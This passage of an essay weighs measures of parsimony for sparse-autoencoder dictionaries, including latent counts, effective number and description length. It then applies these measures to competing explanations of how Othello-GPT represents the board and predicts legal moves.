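The order can also depend on the inputs. Suppose only red circles, green squares and blue triangles occur. The combined dictionary now needs three latents with one active, while the separate one still needs six with two active, so the combined dictionary is better by both measures. If all three colours and all three shapes occur, the combined dictionary is smaller when there are five or fewer combinations, the same size when there are six, and larger when there are seven or more.

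With only those three objects, researchers can't tell from the activation vectors which part of the red-circle vector stands for red and which for circle. But they could show the network a red square and a green circle. If the network represents colour and shape separately, the vectors for these new objects should have the same sum as the vectors for a red circle and a green square. Someone who posits only combined latents has no reason to expect this. This test would be better evidence than either count.

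### Kinds and individuals

Dictionary size is a little like qualitative parsimony, and the active count a little like quantitative parsimony. We can think of the latent for blue as a kind of representation, and each occasion when it is active as one individual of that kind. The separate dictionary then has fewer kinds, and the combined one fewer individuals. Lewis cared only about kinds, so he would have a reason to prefer the separate dictionary, while Nolan's argument about neutrinos would count in favour of the combined one.

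The comparison is loose, however, because the active count is an average per input, while Nolan compared total numbers of neutrinos. We could multiply the active count by the number of inputs to get a total, but that total would depend on how long researchers run the network.

It is also unclear whether each latent is a separate kind. Earlier, we treated 4,000 and 16,000 representations as different numbers of one kind of thing, and by that standard the two dictionaries here contain six and nine individuals of one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judgments of parsimony depend on how we divide the world into kinds. It gives the example of a new particle made of familiar sub-particles in a new arrangement, which may or may not be a new kind of thing. "Blue square" raises the same question if we already accept "blue" and "square".

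The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer would count only fundamental things, not anything made from them. If blue and square are fundamental, a latent for blue squares adds nothing to the count. But the combined dictionary has no latents for blue or square, so a supporter of that dictionary could say that the combinations are fundamental. We can't use Schaffer's rule to decide who is right. Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant also object that scientists do not choose theories in this way.

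### An effective number

Dictionary size gives a latent that is active once in a million inputs the same weight as one that is active half the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a number that takes use into account. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share, p. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and take its exponential:

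H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

effective number = e^H

The logarithms are natural ones. If n latents have equal shares, the effective number is n. Unequal shares make it smaller. Suppose that one of 1,000 latents takes half of the activation and the other 999 share the rest equally. Each of the 999 has a share of 1/1,998, so

H = ½ log 2 + ½ log 1,998 ≈ 4.15

and the effective number is about 63.

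Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. For the 1,000 latents, the Hill number of order 0 is 1,000, the count of all latents that occur at all. The number of order 1 is the 63 we just calculated, and the number of order 2 is about 4. For a dictionary of 50 equally used latents, all three numbers are 50. This dictionary therefore has the lower number at orders 0 and 1, but its number at order 2 is more than twelve times as high.

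Bereska and colleagues choose order 1 because entropy has useful mathematical properties. For example, the joint entropy of independent sets of features is the sum of their entropies. These properties are a good reason to measure information with entropy, but they do not show that a rarely used representation is only a fraction of a representation.

If all nine coloured shapes are equally common and every weight is 1, the effective numbers are 6 for the separate dictionary and 9 for the combined one, the same as their sizes. If instead 92% of the objects are red circles and each of the other eight combinations makes up 1%, the effective numbers are about 2.6 for the separate dictionary and 1.6 for the combined one. The combined dictionary now has the lower effective number, although neither dictionary has changed.

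Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They found some support for this in small networks that reverse a sequence of symbols. The effective number settled at about 12, and performance got worse when they compressed the network to fewer dimensions than that. But the interpretation cannot be right in general if each feature has its own direction. To store 1,000 features without interference, a layer needs 1,000 directions at right angles, even if one feature takes half of the activation and the effective number is only 63.

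To test the measure, the researchers trained 100 toy networks that each represented 20 features with five neurons, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on them. The effective numbers from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values they calculated from the networks' weights. This is good evidence that the measure can rank toy networks by how much they store. It is weaker evidence that the numbers themselves are accurate, because doubling every estimate would not change the correlation.

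The result also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. In one part of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the effective number was 5,600.

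Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure to compare networks analysed with the same SAE settings, rather than as a literal count of features. This is sensible, but it does not help our two researchers, who have one network and two dictionaries.

### Description length

Description length puts dictionary size and active count on a single scale. Imagine that one person wants to send a layer's activation vectors to another. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each input, says which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the general idea: any regularity in data lets us describe the data more briefly. A sequence of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001 over and over fits into a one-line program, while the results of 10,000 coin tosses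 almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The minimum description length principle tells us to choose the hypothesis that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Like Akaike's criterion, this weighs fit against complexity.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. For each input, the sender needs at most about

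active count × (B + log₂(dictionary size))

bits, where B is the number of bits for each weight and the logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one latent. The table shows what this gives for a layer of GPT-2 Small if each weight takes 7 bits:

| What the sender uses | Active count | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | – | – | 5,376 |
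| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but it has a small advantage in this comparison because it reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

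Our two researchers can also use the formula to work out how many fewer active latents would offset a larger dictionary. If 20 latents are active per input and each weight takes 7 bits, the dictionary of 4,000 needs about 379 bits per input and the dictionary of 16,000 needs about 419. Making the dictionary four times as large adds only two bits for each active latent. If the larger dictionary needs 18 active latents instead of 20, its description falls to about 377 bits, slightly shorter than the smaller dictionary's.

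Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, the latents looked like whole digits from the training data. In the narrowest and least sparse, they looked like small fragments or points. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small and simple set of images.

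### When fewer active latents take more bits

Description length and active count can favour different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, each either present or absent, such as "mentions a dog" and "is written in French". One dictionary has a latent for each. The other has three latents: one for dogs in texts that are not French, one for French texts without dogs, and one for French texts with dogs. The second dictionary always has the lower active count, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present.

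Suppose each feature is present in 10% of texts. The table compares a case where the features are independent, so they occur together in 1% of texts, with a case where they occur together in 8%. In the "separate messages" column, the sender transmits each latent without using the values of the others.

| Both features present in | Latents | Active count | Bits per text, separate messages | Bits per text, best code |
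|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% of texts | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of texts | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% of texts | 3 | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

(A text can take less than one bit on average because the sender can encode many texts together.) With separate messages, the dictionary of two is slightly better when the features are independent, but the dictionary of three is better when they usually occur together. Minimizing description length can therefore discourage feature splitting where a sparsity penalty would always encourage it.

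The last column shows where this preference comes from. There are only four possibilities for each text: a dog, French, both or neither. A sender who encodes these four directly needs the same number of bits with either dictionary. One dictionary is better only if the sender has to treat each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because people can understand a long list of features only if they can understand each one without considering all the others. This is reasonable for an explanation that people will read, but it is not evidence about what the network contains.

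### Bits for the coloured shapes

The choice of code makes a larger difference with the coloured shapes. Suppose that all nine are equally common and that the strengths never vary, so the sender only has to say which latents are active. Here are four ways to do this:

| What the sender transmits | Bits per input, six separate latents | Bits per input, nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| One of three colours and one of three shapes, or one of nine combinations | 3.17 | 3.17 |
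| Which two of the six latents, or which one of the nine | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| The name of each active latent in turn | 5.17 | 3.17 |
| Yes or no for every latent | 5.51 | 4.53 |

The first row is the best possible code. There are nine equally likely objects, so any exact description needs at least log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits on average. The separate dictionary also uses log₂ 9 bits, since log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 9. The remaining rows use more because the sender wastes some bits on possibilities that never occur, such as an object that is both red and blue.

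The sender also has to transmit the dictionary. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, with 8 bits for each number, a direction takes 8,000 bits. This table puts all the measures together, first for nine equally common objects and then for the case with only red circles, green squares and blue triangles:

| Measure | Separate, nine objects | Combined, nine objects | Separate, three objects | Combined, three objects |
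|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Active count | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Bits per input, best code | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Bits for the dictionary | 48,000 | 72,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 |

With the best code, both dictionaries need the same number of bits per input, so the ranking depends on the bits needed to describe each dictionary. The separate dictionary takes 24,000 fewer bits when there are nine objects, and the combined one takes 24,000 fewer when there are three.

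With another code, the answer can depend on how much data there is. If the sender names each active latent in turn, the combined dictionary saves exactly 2 bits per input but takes 24,000 more bits to send, so it gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 12,000 inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the bits used to describe the inputs dominate the total in large datasets, because the sender transmits the dictionary only once.

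Some training methods also penalise both the weights on each input and each dictionary item that is used at all. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a loss that combines these two penalties with the reconstruction error, and interprets all three terms as code lengths. Researchers still have to choose how heavily to penalise the weights, and a different choice can favour a different dictionary.

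### The unit and the error

Both dictionaries of coloured shapes consist of single directions, but a sender could also use larger units. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks, which are small groups of directions that are active together. A block could hold the whole circle of weekdays, for example. They added up the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the weights inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, whose bits they spread over all the data.

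Blocks save bits because the sender names a whole group at once. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions, with ten blocks active. Naming the ten active blocks takes about 111 bits. If the same 30,000 directions were separate latents and any 30 could be active, naming the active ones would take about 338 bits. But larger blocks require the sender to transmit more weights. For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. When they allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks still used only about three on average.

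Fel and colleagues also looked at curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model, which respond to curves at different angles. An SAE divided the angles among many latents, while a single block covered every angle. They conclude that the large number of latents comes from the SAE and not from the network. If they are right, the shortest description may have far fewer units than an SAE has latents, but each unit would be more complicated.

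The number of bits also depends on how much error we accept. Fel and colleagues chose the acceptable error by adding errors to DINOv3's activations and checking how well the activations still worked for other tasks. Image classification was hardly worse when a fifth of the variance was lost, but distance estimation required an error of no more than about a tenth. The right amount of error therefore depends on what we want to use the activations for.

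### The invariance theorem

Each comparison so far has depended on a code that someone chose, which Grünwald considers a serious problem for the simple version of the principle. If a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, only one code for the data is reasonable. The hypotheses themselves have no such natural code, and the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Our researchers could even agree on a code in which the single digit 0 stands for the dictionary of 16,000.

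Mathematicians have tried to avoid this by using a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. According to this invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

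|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example. We can turn any Python program into a LISP program by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever the program does.

The constant matters little for a single very long description, but it can matter when we compare two. Changing the language can make one description up to c bits longer and the other up to c bits shorter, so the difference between them can change by up to 2c bits. The order is certain to stay the same only if the original difference is more than 2c bits.

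The constant has no upper limit, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes. *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that for any sequence we can find a machine on which that sequence is as simple as possible. But in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands.

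Even hundreds of bits could be too many for the coloured shapes. The separate dictionary seemed to be 24,000 bits shorter, but a program does not have to store all nine combined directions. It can store five of them and calculate the rest. For example,

green square = green circle + red square − red circle

Five directions take 40,000 bits, so the combined dictionary is now shorter than the separate one, which takes 48,000. But the separate dictionary can be shortened too. Since every object has exactly one colour and one shape, we can add any vector to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any of the sums. We can choose this vector so that the circle direction becomes something simple, such as a 1 followed by 999 zeros, which takes hardly any bits. The program then needs to store only the other five directions, which also takes about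 40,000 bits. The remaining difference in length comes from the two short rules for doing the sums, and it could easily be smaller than the constant. In that case, the separate dictionary could be shorter in one language and the combined one in another.

The constant would stop mattering if one explanation saved bits on every input. A saving of 2 bits per input would add up to two million bits over a million inputs, which no reasonable change of language would reverse. The two dictionaries show no such saving, because a general-purpose program can use the best code, with which both need 3.17 bits per input. When a saving does keep growing, one explanation captures a regularity that the other misses, so the two are not equally good in other respects. Parsimony was supposed to help us choose between explanations that are equally good in other respects, and the choice of language is most likely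 to matter for those.

No computer program can find the shortest program for every dataset, so researchers have to use more limited codes, such as those for SAEs. The invariance theorem does not apply to these codes.

### Whether bits count representations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of simplicity that may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. They class the sparsity of an SAE as parsimony and description length as conciseness. They prefer conciseness for SAEs, partly because it is often unclear what counts as one thing and partly because parsimony counts a very complicated thing the same as a very simple one. They still regard which measure is right for explanations of neural networks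 as an open question.

Conciseness is closer to what philosophers call elegance than to parsimony. Positing more things can make a theory shorter, as with Neptune. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example. Suppose that 20% of texts mention an animal and a quarter of these mention a bird. One dictionary has one latent for birds and one for all other animals. A second dictionary has one latent for all animals, including birds, and one for birds alone. With the second dictionary, the sender can skip the message about birds whenever there is no animal, so describing a text takes about 0.884 bits on average, compared with 0.896 for the first. Both dictionaries have two latents, but the second has the higher active count, 0.25 instead of 0.20.

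Two layers can even need the same number of bits when they have very different numbers of representations. Suppose that one layer has a single latent whose strength takes 1,024 values, all equally likely, and another has ten latents that are each on or off, independently and half the time. Both layers need 10 bits per input. The second has ten times as many representations, but the number of bits doesn't reflect this because it measures how much a layer's representations can distinguish together.

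This may not matter to someone who wants a compact explanation that people can use. Grünwald points out that the minimum description length principle makes sense even if none of the hypotheses is true, so researchers could use it to choose a dictionary even if there is no true number of features. But they would need another argument before treating the shorter description as more likely to be true.

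Code lengths correspond to probabilities, but this doesn't by itself justify ranking explanations by length, because it only restates the choice of code as a choice of prior. A code that gives a hypothesis a length of L bits amounts to giving it a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴸ, so a hypothesis that is one bit shorter starts out twice as probable. In our first calculation for the coloured shapes, the separate dictionary was 24,000 bits shorter than the combined one, which would make it 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable before anyone had looked at the network. Nothing we know about networks justifies such confidence, and it would disappear once someone noticed that five directions are enough.

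## Comparing two explanations of a network that plays Othello

Othello-GPT is a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One explanation of how it does this is that it represents the board. Another is that it applies many rules that each cover a small part of the board. The game is simple enough for us to count what each explanation posits and see which one the counts support.

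Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT like a small language model, with eight layers of 512 dimensions. Each token was one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the training data was 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained the network only to predict the next move, and gave it no information about the rules or even the existence of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The network had not just memorised games, because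 the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from an activation vector. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the seventh layer, but more than 25% wrong on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

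Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board does have a linear form if we label each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

The reason is that the players take turns. Suppose the activation vector has +1 along some direction when the disc on D5 is mine and −1 when it is yours. A black disc on D5 then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. To classify the disc as black or white, a probe has to multiply this number by +1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two activations. Looking only for directions that represent black and white would therefore have missed the network's directions for "mine"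 and "yours".

A high score means little if a simple guess does almost as well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) tested a program that predicts the board from who placed each disc, ignoring any later colour changes. It got about 80% of squares right. In the same tests, the linear probe for black and white got 74%. The linear probe for mine and yours got 99%, making about 92% fewer errors than the program.

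The result does not seem to depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### The local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network gets from the moves to the board and from the board to the next move. They found a neuron in an early layer that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just played A4. This rule sometimes fires when it should not, because it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on whose discs are there. Later layers correct the mistake.

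Neurons in the second half of the network detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns on the board. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, and in three of the middle layers these neurons covered about 75% of all the patterns. Their best guess was that the network has "just a bag of independent heuristics", or rules of thumb, but they could not rule out that it also uses a short, general algorithm.

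Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then chose a line of discs that makes a move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to that line. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. So the neurons affect the moves their trees describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them.

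### Counting the board and the rules

A rule is something the network follows, not a representation. But if a neuron detects a pattern, and later layers use the neuron's output because it stands for that pattern, the neuron represents the pattern by the strict standard. We can therefore count one representation for each pattern that appears in a rule.

We can count the board as one representation, as 64 (one per square), or as 192 (one for each of the three possible states of each square). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) divides it in two more ways. The first uses 67 vectors, one for each square and one for each state. The second uses 19, one for each of the eight rows, eight columns and three states. The probes multiply these vectors together, so the vectors for a row, a column and the state "mine"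 together give the direction for one square being mine.

All of these probes read the board with about 99% accuracy. The probe with the fewest parts, 19, does not have the fewest parameters. It has 65,670, more than the 56,582 for the probe with 67 parts but fewer than the 98,304 for 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses any of these parts.

We can group the rules in just as many ways. Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 would make a move legal on one of the four central squares. These squares are never empty, so only 960 patterns matter. We could instead count one rule for each of the 60 playable squares, each listing all the patterns that make a move there legal. Or we could ignore where on the board a pattern occurs. A line can run in eight directions and trap between one and six discs, which gives 48 types of pattern, or 14 parts if we count the directions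 and lengths separately. We could also count a single rule, since the rulebook covers every pattern with one.

| What we count | Board | Rules | Which has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole thing | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| One item per square | 64 | 60 | Rules |
| Every specific state or pattern | 192 | 960 | Board |
| Parts that can be combined | 19 | 14 | Rules |
| Dimensions or neurons involved | up to 512 | at least 610 | Board |
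| Items active in the opening position | 64 | 4 | Rules |

The last row is a kind of active count. Every square always has a state, but the opening position has only four legal moves, each of which is legal because of just one pattern.

Neither explanation has fewer representations in every row. People can also make either explanation look smaller by comparing numbers from different rows, such as one board with 960 patterns or one rule with 192 features. Counting SAE latents would give another number. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT.

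Both lists are also incomplete. The board explanation needs a way to work out which moves are legal, and adding the 960 patterns to do this brings it to 1,152 representations. The pattern explanation needs a way to track whose disc is on each square, because the patterns refer to "mine" and "yours". If the network has no board, its rules have to work this out from the list of moves, and a huge number of different games can produce the same pattern. Nobody has written out these rules, so we do not know how many there would be.

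### Changing one square

Based on Sober's test with two responses, we can instead ask what causes the network's predictions. If they all depend on one representation of the board, changing a single square in it should change several predictions together, whereas if a separate rule handles each move, changing one rule should affect the prediction for only one move.

Suppose black is about to open the game, with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. Changing the disc on D5 to black changes whether three moves are legal. C5 and D6 become illegal, because each was legal only because it trapped the white disc on D5. F3 becomes legal, because the white disc on E4 now lies between F3 and the black disc on D5.

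Li and colleagues made changes like this inside the network. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for one square, and repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in legal play and 1,000 that cannot:

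| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Can occur in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Cannot occur in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Changing one square typically affects two or three moves, as the errors without the edit show. After the edit, the network got nearly all of these moves right. It cannot have memorised the boards that never occur in legal play, but it may have learned rules for the individual lines on them.

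Nanda and colleagues got similar results, an average of 0.10 errors, by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" in every layer. When they made an occupied square empty, the average was 0.02. The probes had learned only to read the board, so the researchers did not need to specify which moves should change.

When Lin and colleagues switched off pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of each neuron's own move fell by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other moves changed by only 0.03%. The network therefore seems to have both variables for squares, which affect several moves, and pattern neurons, which mostly affect one.

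### Writing a whole board into one layer

One objection is that these experiments changed several layers, and therefore more than one variable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the network's running total to scratch paper, on which some layers gradually build the board while others already use it. Editing one layer may therefore leave earlier information in place, although the paper notes that such an edit still had some effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

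Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested edits to a single layer. In one method, they shifted the activation vector just far enough for a linear probe to decode the new board. In another, they trained a small network to turn a board into an activation vector, and replaced the original vector with its output. They scored the edited model's predictions for the squares whose legality should change, from −1 (matching the old board) to +1 (matching the new one). Both methods scored about +0.8 on ordinary Othello.

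Overwriting the vector is the more informative test because the new vector contains only what can be worked out from the board. It doesn't contain the order of the earlier moves, yet the later layers still predict mostly the right moves. In Sober's terms, the board seems to screen off the earlier moves from the prediction. Both methods worked best about halfway through the network and failed in the last few layers, probably because the network had computed the legal moves by then.

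Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on simpler versions of the game. In two of these, players could place a disc next to any of their own discs. In two, trapped discs did not change colour. The probe scores in this table run from 0, for always guessing a square's most common state, to 1 for a perfect reading:

| Game | Probe score | Effect of shifting the vector | Effect of overwriting it |
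|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no colour changes | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

A probe can read the board in all four games, but editing that board inside the network works reliably only in ordinary Othello. In the last game, every match fills the board with the same checkerboard, so the colour of a disc depends only on its square. Even a probe of an untrained network scores perfectly there. Counting everything a probe can read would include colours that the network doesn't need to represent separately. The failed edits are a better reason to leave these colours out than the smaller count that results.

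A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the failure may come from the editing method. In the game with simpler placement and no colour changes, overwriting the vector worked, with a score of +0.86, when the researchers trained the method for one particular move number.

### What the edits leave open

Successful edits do not show how many representations the board consists of. Lee and colleagues edited the board in three ways, using 192 separate directions, 67 parts or 19 parts, and all three gave almost no errors. They could also change several squares at once by adding edits together. This suggests that the squares can vary separately, which is a reason not to treat the board as one indivisible representation, but it does not favor any of the three divisions over the others.

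A similar question arises for networks that learn more than one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Editing the network's board in the variant worked nearly as well with the directions for the squares in ordinary Othello as with the variant's own directions. This suggests that the network has one shared board instead of two. But the directions differ more for squares where the two games are more likely to disagree, so whether we count one board or two depends on how much difference we allow.

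Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit that helps determine which game's rules the network applies. They tested it on openings that are legal in both games and considered only next moves that are legal in just one. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, 0.48 went to those legal in ordinary Othello. They could raise this share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01 by adjusting the circuit. The network can therefore use mostly the same representation of the board for both games and still apply different rules.

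The board explanation is much better supported for networks trained on random games than for those trained on games by expert human players. Li and colleagues trained another network on expert games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a test of such a network by Vafa and colleagues, in which two different openings led to the same board. The network predicted a move after one opening that it rejected after the other, so its predictions did not depend only on the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on random games passed tests of this kind.

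### Rules that compute a board

The two explanations may both be true. Lin and colleagues do not deny that Othello-GPT represents the board. They think it uses many local rules to work out the state of each square, and more local rules to find the legal moves. Singh and colleagues also describe these as two steps, and the questions in their decision trees are about the state of the board. If both explanations are true, "it represents the board" describes what the network has worked out by its middle layers, and "it applies many local rules" describes how it works that out and how it then finds the legal moves.

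The design of the network makes this plausible. A simple program would work out the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. One commenter on the report by Lin and colleagues points out that a program for checking legal moves also looks like a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If a short description can generate all the rules, they may amount to one algorithm that the network carries out in parallel. We would then count one rule or 960, depending on whether we counted the description or the checks.

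The interventions do count against a stricter version of the rule explanation, in which rules lead directly from the list of moves to the next move and the network never represents the squares. For networks trained on random games of ordinary Othello, this version has trouble explaining why researchers can change one square and get the right changes to several moves. It has even more trouble explaining why they can replace an entire activation vector with one made only from a board.

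The network may still make some predictions without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler clues may be enough, such as whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network may use both the board and some shortcuts.

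It is also unclear how much of the network's computation consists of local rules. More than half the neurons that Singh and colleagues studied in one layer did not fit a simple tree. They also cite *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), which describes circuits that carry changes in ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow such rules. So the remaining dispute is mostly about how the network computes the board and how often it uses shortcuts.

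If the network has both a board and local rules, we should not choose between the two lists by their length. We need the squares to explain why changing one disc alters several moves together, and the pattern neurons to explain why switching some of them off makes one move less likely but has little effect on other moves.
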